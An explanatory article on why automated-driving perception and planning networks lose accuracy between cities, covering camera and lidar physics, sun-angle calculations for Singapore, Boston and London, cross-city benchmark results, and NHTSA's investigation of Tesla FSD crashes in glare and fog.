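# Climate, sun angle, vegetation and building materials as causes of performance drops when driving systems change city

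## What a camera and a lidar record in a new city, and how a drop is measured

To build an automated driving system, engineers fit a car with cameras, and often with lidars (laser scanners that measure distance), drive it around a city, and train a neural network on the recordings to label the scene, find other road users or plan a path. The network often performs worse in a new city (the target city) than in the city where the recordings were made (the source city). This is partly why self-driving cars have spread one city at a time. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), companies usually collect new recordings of human driving in each city and retrain the network on them, which is slow and expensive.

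Some differences between two cities are in appearance, such as the height of the sun, how often it rains or snows, whether trees keep their leaves all year, and whether buildings are brick or glass. Others, such as larger cars, wider junctions and driving on the left, would still show in a plain line drawing. To measure how much of the performance drop comes from appearance alone, we need to know what the sensors record.

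### Cameras

A camera measures light, within limits. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Exposure HDR Imaging*, a review of methods that combine several exposures of one scene, write the raw value of a pixel $p$ as

$$I(p) = \min\left\{\frac{\Phi(p)\,\Delta t}{g} + I_0 + e(p),\; I_{max}\right\}$$

where $\Phi$ is the light power that reaches the pixel, $\Delta t$ the exposure time, $g$ the gain setting, $I_0$ a constant offset for black, $e$ the noise and $I_{max}$ the largest value the sensor can record. Above $I_{max}$ every surface gets the same value, so a sunlit white van against a bright sky can lose its outline. In deep shadow the noise swamps the signal. A longer exposure lifts dark pixels out of the noise and pushes more of the bright ones over the limit.

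A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one picture. Real scenes can reach 100,000,000:1, compared with 256:1 for an ordinary 8-bit image, according to *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026). Car cameras have a wider range than ordinary ones. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) put the flagship sensors of its day at 120 decibels, or 1,000,000:1, but the most extreme scenes exceed that by a factor of a hundred. Standard examples are tunnel mouths and scenes at dawn and dusk, when the sun elevation (the angle of the sun above the horizon) is small.

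Most cameras choose one exposure for the whole frame, so the brightness of the sky affects how a parked car appears in the image. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) describes how a short exposure that keeps the sky from saturating makes cars in the shade harder to make out. In the study's simulated scenes, though, a network using one well-chosen exposure detected cars about as well, on average, as one using a combination of several exposures. Limited dynamic range therefore seems to matter more in particular scenes than on average, so its effect in a city depends on how often such scenes occur there.

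$\Phi$ is the quantity that changes from city to city. It depends on how much light falls on a surface and what share of that light the surface reflects. Sun, cloud, paint and foliage therefore all affect the image through $\Phi$, so a single pixel cannot show whether a wall is pale or in strong sun.

### Lidars

A lidar brings its own light. It fires a short infrared pulse and times the echo, and half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance; a wall 30 metres away answers after 200 nanoseconds. Each echo, or lidar return, becomes a point with a distance and an intensity. How strong the echo is depends on the surface, the distance and the air. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give the full relation, which for uniform air and a fixed sensor comes down to

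$$P(R) \propto \frac{\rho}{R^2}\, e^{-2\alpha R}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reflectance of the surface, $R$ is its distance, and $\alpha$ is the extinction coefficient, roughly the fraction of light that the air scatters or absorbs per metre. The factor of 2 is there because the light travels to the surface and back.

In clear air, doubling the distance cuts the echo to a quarter. Li and colleagues tested with boards that reflected 5, 50 and 90 per cent of the light. At equal distance, the 90 per cent board returns 18 times as much power as the 5 per cent board, and in clear air a sensor with a fixed detection threshold would pick it up a little over four times as far away. If the air removes about 1 per cent of the light per metre, a surface at 50 metres loses 63 per cent of its echo and one at 100 metres loses 86 per cent. Rain lowers $\rho$ as well as raising $\alpha$, because a film of water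 weakens a surface's diffuse reflection.

Sunlight adds noise to a lidar's signal. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, sets the limit of detection at the point where the peak of the echo is five times the random fluctuation of the background. Sunlight reflected from a surface into the detector hardly weakens with distance, because the area in the detector's view grows as fast as the light from each point weakens. The laser echo does weaken with distance, so strong sun shortens the lidar's range. The effect also depends on the angle at which the sun strikes the surface.

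In bad light, a camera still records a full image, though a dark or washed-out one, whereas a lidar records no point at all when an echo falls below its detection threshold. But a lidar works at night, and shadows on the road don't affect it. Light should therefore affect mainly cameras, while surfaces and weather should affect both sensors.

### Three kinds of shift

An appearance shift is a change in how the same kind of scene looks to a sensor while shapes, layout and behaviour stay the same, such as the same crossroads in wet and dry weather. A geometric shift is a change in the sizes of objects or the layout of roads. Las Vegas has busy intersections with up to eight parallel lanes in each direction. A behavioural shift is a change in how road users move. Pittsburgh drivers follow a local custom about who goes first in a left turn, and traffic in Singapore keeps left. The layout and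 behaviour examples come from *NuPlan* (2021), a planning benchmark with recordings from four cities.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, put the boundary into symbols. They treat a driving scene as a joint distribution of appearance $A$ and geometry $G$, which factorises as

$$P(A, G) = P(A \mid G)\,P(G)$$

The probability of a scene is the probability that its structure occurs, $P(G)$, times the probability of its appearance given that structure, $P(A \mid G)$. A pure appearance shift changes $P(A \mid G)$ but not $P(G)$. The correct path for the car then stays the same, and any change in the planned path must come from the change in appearance.

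Researchers distinguish appearance, geometry and behaviour in different ways. Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2022), in *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving*, a lidar benchmark, count car size as appearance, together with vegetation, weather and season. Car size counts as geometry here, because a car's length does not change with the light. Their choice still makes sense for lidar, because a network that works on points alone can use only shape, and a tree changes shape when it loses its leaves. Geometry and behaviour are also hard to separate. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues base their method on the hypothesis that the map determines much of the difference in how one ought to drive in two cities.

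### The scores

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures how well a network assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point. The score for each class is the number of pixels or points that both the network and a human annotator assigned to it, divided by the number that at least one of them did. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes. If each marks 100 pixels as road and they agree on 80, the score for road is 80/120, or 67 per cent.

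Average precision (AP) measures how well a network detects objects. Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the network reports. Lowering the network's confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, and AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. A reported object counts as correct only if it matches a real one. Many benchmarks require the two objects' boxes to overlap by some minimum, such as an intersection over union of 0.5. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a dataset from Boston and Singapore used in many cross-city experiments, instead requires the boxes' centres to lie within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres of each other, and averages AP over the four thresholds. The aim was to separate finding an object from judging its size and orientation. A detector that draws every car in the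 target city half a metre too long can therefore fail a strict overlap test but pass the nuScenes one, so nuScenes AP may not reflect part of a geometric shift.

L2 error and collision rate are the common scores for an end-to-end planner, a model that turns sensor input directly into a path for the car. *SV-WAM* (2026) uses both in their usual form. L2 error is the distance in metres between the planned position and the position the human driver reached, averaged over 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead. Collision rate is the percentage of planned paths that would hit another road user in the recording.

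Both scores are open-loop, meaning that the planner proposes a path but the recording continues as the human drove it. In a closed-loop test the planner drives, normally in a simulator, so a small error changes its next input and can grow. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and closed-loop driving score across seven planners, where −1 would mean perfect prediction. With so few planners, this correlation is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.43). The planner with the lowest L2 error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score. Open-loop scores that check for collisions, road edges and progress did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

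A small rise in L2 error when the surroundings look different is weak evidence of robust vision. Earlier work cited in the same study showed that a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes. A planner that relies on such inputs will lose little accuracy when the camera images change.

### A low score and a transfer drop

Take two invented cities, A and B. A network trained in A scores 60 mIoU in A and 45 in B, and it is tempting to say that the move cost 15 points. Now train the same network on an equal amount of data from B. If it scores 48 there, B is simply the harder city, with denser crowds or more clutter, and the move cost 3 points. If it scores 70, B is the easier city and the move cost 25. With $S_{AB}$ for the score of a model trained in A and tested in B, the arithmetic is

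$$S_{AA} - S_{AB} = \underbrace{(S_{AA} - S_{BB})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{(S_{BB} - S_{AB})}_{\text{transfer drop}}$$

The in-domain reference is the score of a model trained and tested in the target city. To isolate the transfer drop, this score has to be compared with that of a model trained elsewhere and tested in the same target city. If the reference is 48 and the model trained elsewhere scores 45, the drop can be reported as a difference of 3 points or as a ratio of the two scores (45/48, or 94 per cent of the reference).

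*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying such shifts in many disciplines, illustrates the problem with a network that learns to find wheat heads in European fields and is then tested on North American ones. If the North American wheat grows more densely, the score will be low however the network was trained. Training a reference network on the target alone takes as many labelled examples from the target as from the source, and researchers rarely have that many. *WILDS* therefore often mixes some target data into the training set, usually replacing source data to keep the set the same size. For wheat, the network trained on the mixed set scored 63.3 per cent and the one trained only on European data scored 49.6, so the gap of 13.7 points does reflect the move to North America.

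Driving studies are less consistent about this. *CityGen* (2026) trains models on Singapore and tests them in Boston, alongside a reference model trained on both cities. This controls for the difficulty of Boston, but the reference model also learns from more data, which may explain part of its lead. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests a planner called SparseDrive, trained only on Boston, in both cities. Its L2 error was 0.61 metres in Boston and 1.32, 1.06 and 1.08 metres in the Singapore districts of Holland Village, One-North and Queenstown. The reference is the Boston score, so we can't tell how much of the increase a planner trained in Singapore would share. Districts with similar L2 errors can also have very different collision rates, which were 0.45 per cent in One-North and 0.10 per cent in Queenstown.

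### Cities differ in everything at once

Even when measured correctly, a transfer drop is a single number that combines the effects of all the differences between two cities. Caesar and colleagues recorded Boston and Singapore from two Renault Zoes with identical sensor layouts, but the cities still differ in vegetation, buildings, vehicles, road markings and the side of the road people drive on. A model that fails in Singapore may have failed because of any of these differences.

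Most pairs of datasets were recorded with different sensors. Sanchez and colleagues measured how much a sensor difference alone can lower scores by deleting every second laser line from a German dataset and testing six networks on the thinned copy. Five lost between about 5 and 8 points of mIoU, and the sixth lost nearly 20, although the streets and cars were the same. They also found that lidar intensity can transfer poorly between datasets. On a Chinese university campus, three of the six networks scored 6 to 8.5 points higher when trained without intensity, while the other three barely changed. They suspect differences in sensors and firmware, but different paint and walls would also change intensity, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

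Labels also miss some of what changes between cities. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotations cover only categories defined beforehand. For example, no standard label records that pedestrians wear hats more often in one city than in another. Weather tests can also contain unlabelled differences, because a rainy test set often comes from another place as well, as *The Constant Eye* notes.

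Researchers use three methods to isolate the effects of individual conditions. Some record the same streets in different light, weather or seasons. The traffic still varies between drives, and this method can't test the effect of building materials because they stay the same. Others use a generative model to restyle recorded images, which leaves the layout almost unchanged. Simulation gives the tightest control because researchers can change one setting at a time, but its surfaces are rendered, not real.

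## Sun angle in tropical and temperate cities

Many differences between cities are hard to put a number on, but anyone can calculate the sun's elevation from the latitude, date and time. At noon it is

$$e = 90^\circ - |\varphi - \delta|$$

where $\varphi$ is the latitude and $\delta$ is the solar declination, the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead that day. The declination runs from 23.4° south in late December to 23.4° north in late June, passing zero at the equinoxes in March and September. South counts as negative, so at noon in Boston (42.4° north) the December sun reaches 90° − (42.4° + 23.4°), or about 24°. An object of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $h/\tan e$ on level ground, which comes to 22 metres for a 10-metre tree.

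| City | Latitude | Noon sun and shadow of a 10 m tree, December | Equinoxes | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.35° N | 65°, 5 m | 89°, 0.2 m | 68°, 4 m |
| Boston | 42.4° N | 24°, 22 m | 48°, 9 m | 71°, 3 m |
| London | 51.5° N | 15°, 37 m | 39°, 13 m | 62°, 5 m |

At noon in December, the shadow of a 10-metre tree could cover ten lanes in London and little more than one in Singapore, assuming lanes 3.5 metres wide. In June, however, the noon sun is higher in Boston than in Singapore. A full year of training data from Boston therefore includes both high and low midday sun, while data from Singapore include only high midday sun.

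### How long the sun stays low

Every city has low sun after sunrise and before sunset. How long it lasts follows from the general formula for elevation,

$$\sin e = \sin\varphi \sin\delta + \cos\varphi \cos\delta \cos H$$

where $H$ is the angle through which the Earth has turned since noon, at 15° an hour. At an equinox $\delta$ is zero and the sun rises six hours before noon, so $t$ hours after sunrise the formula becomes $\sin e = \cos\varphi \sin(15^\circ t)$. While the angles are small, this is close to

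$$e \approx 15^\circ \, t \cos\varphi$$

The sun therefore climbs at 15° an hour in Singapore, 11° in Boston and 9° in London. In the table below, "low" means no more than 15° above the horizon. Civil twilight lasts from sunset until the sun is 6° below the horizon.

| City | Time from sunrise to 15°, equinox | Sun below 15°, late December | Civil twilight, equinox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 60 minutes | 2.2 hours of a 12-hour day | 21 minutes |
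| Boston | 82 minutes | 3.7 hours of a 9-hour day | 28 minutes |
| London | 98 minutes | practically the whole day of under 8 hours | 33 minutes |

London's twilight is longer still at the solstices, at about 40 minutes in December and 48 in June, while Singapore's hardly changes.

The direction of the low sun also differs between cities. In Singapore the sun never rises or sets more than about 24° from due east or west, so when it is low it shines along roads that run roughly east–west. In London in December it rises about 40° south of east, stays low as it crosses the southern sky, and sets about 40° south of west, so a car heading south at midday faces the sun.

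Cloud reduces these differences. Long-term weather-station averages show bright sunshine in December for roughly a third of daylight hours in Singapore, half in Boston and a little under a quarter in London. If cloud were equally likely at all hours, Singapore would get a little under an hour of unobstructed low sun a day, and Boston and London nearly two each. This estimate is rough because tropical cloud often builds up during the afternoon, but it suggests that a camera is exposed to no more glare in London's winter than in Boston's, despite London's low sun.

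Recording hours can matter as much as latitude. If a survey car drove only between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. solar time, the sun would be above about 40° on every day of the year in Singapore, but at 15° or less in London in late December. The two recordings would have no sun elevations in common, although both cities have low sun at some time of day.

### Low sun in a camera image

If a level camera's view extends 20° above the horizon, the sun can appear in its images in Singapore for about 80 minutes after sunrise and 80 minutes before sunset, and in London in December all day.

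When a low sun is in the camera's view, the first effect is saturation. The sun's disc is roughly a million times as bright as the road, which is about the full brightness range of a good car camera. Pixels saturate across the disc and often across much of the sky around it, so a traffic light in that area may disappear from the image.

The camera then shortens its exposure, which darkens the road, parked cars and people on the pavement. The sides facing the camera are already in shade because the sun is behind them. A pedestrian becomes a dark outline whose clothes, face and direction of gaze are hard to make out.

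Some of the sunlight also goes astray before it reaches the sensor. Dust on the windscreen and imperfections in the lens scatter it across the picture as a pale veil, usually called glare. A veil lowers contrast even where no pixel saturates. The contrast between two surfaces of brightness $L_1$ and $L_2$, under a veil of brightness $V$, is

$$C = \frac{L_1 - L_2}{L_1 + L_2 + 2V}$$

A lit traffic lamp might be three times as bright as its housing, so that $L_1 = 3$ and $L_2 = 1$. Without a veil, the contrast is 0.5. With $V = 4$, it falls to 0.17, although the lamp emits just as much light. Correcting the brightness afterwards can increase the contrast again, but it also amplifies the noise. Dirt makes these effects worse, so two cars on the same road at the same minute can record very different pictures.

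Lens flare is light that bounces between the glass surfaces inside the lens. It forms bright, sometimes coloured spots on a line through the sun and the centre of the image. The spots move as the car turns. A network can misclassify a spot as a lamp or fail to detect an object the spot covers.

Traffic light recognition can also fail when a low sun is behind the car, because sunlight shines straight into the lamps and the coloured lenses reflect enough of it to make an unlit lamp look lit. When a red lamp is bright enough to saturate the sensor's red channel, the green and blue channels keep rising, so the lamp looks more orange or white in the image.

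Shadows can cause problems even when the sun is outside the camera's view. The edge of a long shadow across a lane can look like a kerb or the border of a new surface, and a lane marking that passes from sun into shade changes brightness halfway along. Rows of trees or railings cast striped shadows that flicker across the image as the car moves.

### Overhead sun

A high sun stays out of a forward camera's view, so it causes little direct glare, but it lights upright surfaces less strongly than the road. When the sun is at elevation $e$, a level road receives direct sunlight in proportion to $\sin e$, and an upright surface facing the sun receives it in proportion to $\cos e$. The ratio of upright to level is therefore $1/\tan e$, which is also the ratio of a shadow's length to the object's height.

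When the back of a van faces the noon sun in December, it gets less than half as much direct light as the surrounding road in Singapore, but 3.7 times as much in London. Near the equinoxes, upright surfaces in Singapore get almost no direct sun at noon and are lit mainly by the sky and the road. Drivers' faces, wheel arches and the undersides of vehicles look dark, while pale concrete may be so bright that the white markings painted on it are hard to see. Shadows are short but dark, because direct sun makes up a larger share of the light on open road when the sun is high.

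A camera moved from Singapore to London in winter records longer shadows, and surfaces that were usually darker than the road can become brighter than it. A network that has learned to expect dark vehicles on bright ground may therefore perform worse, even though the vehicles' shapes have not changed.

### Sunlight in a lidar

How much range a lidar loses to sunlight follows from the noise model in Guo's analysis. For light counted photon by photon, the random fluctuation of the background grows with the square root of the background, which is proportional to the reflectance $\rho$ of the surface times the sunlight $S$ that falls on it. At the longest range the lidar can manage, the echo, proportional to $\rho/R^2$ in clear air, only just stands out from that fluctuation:

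$$\frac{\rho}{R_{max}^2} \propto \sqrt{\rho S} \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_{max} \propto \left(\frac{\rho}{S}\right)^{1/4}$$

When sunlight is the main source of noise, four times as much sun shortens lidar range by 29 per cent. Pale surfaces also lose part of their advantage because they reflect more sunlight as well as more laser light. A test board that reflects 90 per cent of the light can then be detected from about twice as far away as one that reflects 5 per cent, down from a little over four times as far.

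The sun's angle affects how far away a lidar can detect different surfaces. Range falls with the fourth root of the sunlight on a surface, so the differences between cities are modest. At noon in December, an upright surface facing the sun gets 2.3 times as much direct light in London as in Singapore, which would make a lidar's range to it 19 per cent shorter in London. This overstates the loss, because light from a low sun passes through more air and arrives dimmer. Range to the road surface is shorter in Singapore, where the higher sun puts more direct light on the road.

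Cameras and lidars also perform worst in different directions relative to the sun. A camera has the most trouble when the car drives towards a low sun. A lidar facing that way loses the few measurements aimed at the sun, but it measures the shaded sides of the vehicles ahead. When the car drives away from the sun, the lidar has more noise because the vehicles ahead are sunlit, while the camera has an evenly lit scene. A car with both sensors is therefore less affected by sun angle than a car with only cameras.

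### Tesla's camera-only system in glare, fog and dust

A network that scores well on average can still fail completely for the few seconds when a car drives into a low sun, and on public roads such a failure can lead to a crash.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes of this kind since October 2024. They involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that controls the car while a human supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone and added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

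NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the summary that opened its investigation, lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of poor visibility caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, on 28 November 2023 in Rimrock, Arizona, according to Shakir (2024) in The Verge. Another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

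By the time NHTSA finished this preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes the count may be incomplete, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented the company from identifying such crashes uniformly.

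The case then moved to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA's opening document for this stage, under the same title, widens the scope to about 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. It also narrows the alleged defect from FSD's reaction to poor visibility, which NHTSA was examining in 2024, to the degradation detection system's possible failure to recognise that the cameras are impaired and warn the driver in time.

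Any camera loses detail in glare, and a supervised system can cope with this if it hands over to the driver early enough. To do so, its warning software must judge when glare has degraded the image. If it reacts to every low sun, a driver in a northern winter will get warnings all day and learn to ignore them, but if it reacts only to severe glare, the warning may come too late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026) asks Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and what it gave up in return. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

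Tesla's published defence relies largely on updates. It began developing a new version of the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. NHTSA says it is also concerned about the updated system, and in March it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

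On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network works from raw sensor values, which could preserve contrast that ordinary image processing discards. But it could not recover detail from a saturated pixel or remove the noise that scattered sunlight adds. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of the capability, test results and a list of the cars that use it. The agency has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and has asked whether Elon Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is accurate.

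This evidence does not yet give a crash rate for glare, because NHTSA does not say how many of the nine crashes involved glare rather than fog or dust, or how many miles FSD drove in each condition. Answers to some of the July requests would help. One request is for the distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, which would directly show how much glare reduces that distance. Another is for the date, time, latitude and longitude of each crash, which is enough to work out the sun's position.

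Tesla had until 12 August to answer, but on 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on the crash details, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla had said it needed more time to locate and compile the material. The public may see little of it. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the page for the first stage of the case were either fully redacted or devoted to Tesla's requests for redaction (*Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*).

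## Boston and Singapore: what models lose between a temperate and a tropical city

Boston and Singapore are a convenient pair for testing because nuScenes covers both with the same sensor layout, so a drop in performance between them can't come from a different camera or lidar. Many other differences could cause it, including the height of the midday sun, the trees (most of Singapore's stay green all year, and many of Boston's don't), the buildings, the road layout and the side of the road people drive on.

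*Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) uses a split of the dataset with 390 training scenes and 77 test scenes from Boston, and 310 and 73 from Singapore. A scene lasts about 20 seconds, so a planner trained on one city learns from roughly two hours of driving, which is little driving to capture a city's full range of light. Season also matters, because Boston drives recorded only in summer would contain neither low midday sun nor bare trees. None of the experiments below breaks down its results by season or sun elevation.

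### Camera and lidar networks

An early experiment on this pair of cities, *xMUDA* (Jaritz, Vu and colleagues, 2019), scored camera and lidar separately. It trained one network to label lidar points from the front camera's image and another to label them from the point cloud. On the nuScenes dataset, it measured how well networks trained on American scenes labeled scenes from Singapore, and how well networks trained on daytime scenes labeled night scenes.

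Jaritz and colleagues also tried a form of adaptation that uses recordings from the target but no labels. Each network learns to predict the other's output, and both then train again on the labels they were most confident about. The scores are mIoU:

| Test | Camera | Lidar | Both, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| US to Singapore, source labels only | 53.4 | 46.5 | 61.3 |
| US to Singapore, adapted | 61.1 | 54.1 | 63.2 |
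| Day to night, source labels only | 42.2 | 41.2 | 47.8 |
| Day to night, adapted | 47.1 | 46.7 | 50.8 |

A camera network trained with labels from Singapore scored 66.4 there. The American camera network scored 13 points lower in Singapore, reaching 80 per cent of that score.

Night scenes may be harder for any network, including one trained at night, so the fact that scores are lower at night than in Singapore doesn't show that darkness reduces performance more than a new country does. The gains from adaptation are a better guide, because a method that uses no new labels can recover only what the network could in principle have got right. Adaptation raised the camera score by 7.7 points in Singapore and 4.9 at night.

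The lidar gained 7.6 points with adaptation, about as much as the camera. Jaritz and colleagues expected nightfall to make little difference to a lidar, so the lidar should have gained very little if light were the main difference between Boston and Singapore. The shape of the scene must have changed as well, whether the vehicles, the streets or how objects are positioned in them.

The lidar also gained 5.5 points at night, where light can't be the reason. Perhaps the night scenes show different streets and traffic, or learning from a second network helps regardless of any shift. Either way, some of the gain in Singapore may not be due to the city itself.

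The third test in *xMUDA* shows why a shared sensor layout is useful. It moved models from A2D2, recorded with three sparse 16-layer lidars, to SemanticKITTI, recorded with one dense 64-layer lidar. Adaptation raised the lidar network's score by 11.9 points, more than it did between Boston and Singapore.

These scores also leave out much of what a visitor would notice about a tropical city, because trees and buildings all counted as background. The labels came from boxes that annotators had drawn around objects. A point inside a car's box was labeled car, and a point outside every box was labeled background. Mistaking a hedge for a wall therefore did not lower a network's score, and mistaking it for a van lowered it slightly. The later journal version, *Cross-modal Learning for Domain Adaptation in 3D Semantic Segmentation* (Jaritz, Vu and colleagues, 2021), added tests on newer nuScenes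 labels that annotators assigned point by point.

### A planner that failed in one direction

Naeinian and colleagues tested whole planners, in particular LAW (latent world model), which turns camera images into a path. They trained it in one city and ran it in the other without adjusting it. Its encoder, the part that turns images into features, was a Swin Transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs.

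A planner trained in Boston had an L2 error of 0.60 metres when tested there. In Singapore its error rose to 5.86 metres, 9.77 times as high, and the share of its plans that would have hit something rose from 0.32 to 6.19 per cent. A planner trained in Singapore had an error of 1.11 metres in Boston, only 1.28 times its error in Singapore.

Both ratios compare errors in two different test cities, so they mix the transfer drop with a difference in difficulty. Comparing planners within the same test city separates the two. Planners tested in the city where they were trained had an error of 0.87 metres in Singapore and 0.60 metres in Boston, so Singapore was harder even for a local planner. In Singapore, the Boston planner's error was 6.7 times the local planner's. In Boston, the Singapore planner's error was 1.11 metres, or 1.9 times the local planner's. The imbalance between the two directions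 is smaller than in the original ratios but still large.

Naeinian and colleagues suggest that the Boston planner's failure in Singapore comes from the switch in driving side. That explanation is incomplete, since a planner moving from Singapore to Boston has to switch sides too. Aiming for the wrong side of a two-lane road would also put the car only about 3.5 metres off, whereas the Boston planner was 8.14 metres off after three seconds. Much of the error must lie in its speed or in where it turned.

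Sun angle does not explain the imbalance any better. If it were the main cause, the planner trained in Singapore should do worse, because Boston's low midday winter sun would be new to it. The short nuScenes recordings may not cover Boston's full range of sun angles, but even then sun angle would not explain why the planner trained in Boston does so much worse.

The cities may not be the cause of the imbalance. Naeinian and colleagues trained each model once, so it is unclear how much the result would change with a different random seed. The imbalance also reversed when they replaced Swin with another encoder, I-JEPA, and apparently kept training it along with the planner. The error then grew by a factor of about 6 from Boston to Singapore and nearly 8 from Singapore to Boston.

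### Whether a better encoder removes the drop

The main claim of the study is that much of this loss depends on how the encoder learned to see. Besides Swin, Naeinian and colleagues tried encoders pretrained without labels. I-JEPA learns by hiding parts of an image and predicting their features from the rest. Some versions learned from ImageNet and others from nuScenes itself. Many were frozen, meaning that the encoder stayed unchanged while the planner learned to drive on top of it. These are four of the results for planners trained in Boston:

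| Encoder | Pretrained on | L2 error in Singapore | Relative to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, with labels | ImageNet | 5.86 m | 9.77 times |
| I-JEPA, large, frozen | ImageNet | 5.87 m | 9.78 times |
| I-JEPA, small, frozen, square images | nuScenes | 4.05 m | 6.64 times |
| I-JEPA, small, frozen, rectangular images | nuScenes | 0.95 m | 1.20 times |

The last row looks like good evidence that appearance causes the drop. Only the encoder differs from the first row, with the planner and its training unchanged, and the drop almost vanishes. If a better encoder is enough to drive in Singapore, the roads and the other drivers can't have been the main problem.

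The other rows make this hard to believe. The frozen general-purpose encoder lost as much as Swin, even though it had learned from photographs of every kind and ought to cope with a change of light or foliage. Its plans did collide less often, in 1.76 per cent of cases against 6.19. The small I-JEPA that took square images had four times the error in Singapore of the one that took rectangular images, although the two had the same architecture and pretraining data and the city's appearance was the same for both.

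As an extra check, Naeinian and colleagues trained three encoders from random starting values, with no pretraining. When tested in Singapore after training in Boston, the planners using these encoders had errors between 3.64 and 3.78 metres, clearly lower than those using Swin or the large frozen I-JEPA. This result also weakens the claim that good visual features protect a planner from a change of city. If the claim were true, the planners that started without such features should have had the largest errors.

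With the best encoder, the planner trained in Singapore had an error of 4.52 metres when tested in Singapore, while the planner trained in Boston had an error of 0.95 metres on the same streets. Differences in light or layout would not make the Boston-trained planner nearly five times as accurate as the one trained locally. Inconsistent training would explain the gap, and could also explain the good result.

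The figures need some caution. The ratio of 1.20 is based on an error of 0.79 metres in Boston, but the study's supplement lists 1.38 metres for the same model. For several other encoders pretrained on nuScenes, the supplement lists identical errors for the home city and the foreign one at one, two and three seconds. The square I-JEPA, for example, has errors of 2.42, 4.04 and 5.68 metres in both. Two different sets of scenes are very unlikely to produce the same three numbers, so some of these entries are probably copying errors. The two ImageNet encoders in the table don't have this problem.

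A ratio can also be low because the error in Boston was already high. The planner with a frozen DINOv2, another encoder pretrained without labels, had an error of 1.53 metres in Boston and only 2.5 times that in Singapore.

Even if the 1.20 holds up, its meaning depends on which images were used to pretrain the encoder. Naeinian and colleagues don't state that they excluded images of Singapore. If they included them, the result would show that prior exposure to the target city helps, which is some support for appearance as a cause. But those images show Singapore's junctions and vehicles as well as its light. The encoder processes everything in the images, including geometry, so we can't tell from its improvement which part of the scene caused the performance drop.

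### Four cities instead of two

Naeinian and colleagues ran a second set of tests on NAVSIM, a benchmark with recordings from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A simulated car follows the planner's proposed path for a few seconds while other road users move as recorded. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, safety margins, comfort and progress. They tested TransFuser, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, with a standard supervised image encoder.

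| Trained in | Hours of training data | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 72.7 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12.1 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 9.7 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 5.8 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100.3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The planner trained in Boston scored 73.3 in Boston and 41.5 in Singapore. The planner trained in Singapore scored 41.0 there, and the American planners did at least as well, so there was no transfer drop relative to the local planner.

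The cities are not interchangeable. Singapore has by far the least training data, so a planner trained only there is a weak baseline. A fairer measure is how far the best planner trained in another city falls short of the one trained on all four cities. That gap is 14.6 points in Singapore, 14.4 in Boston, 13.1 in Las Vegas and 20.6 in Pittsburgh.

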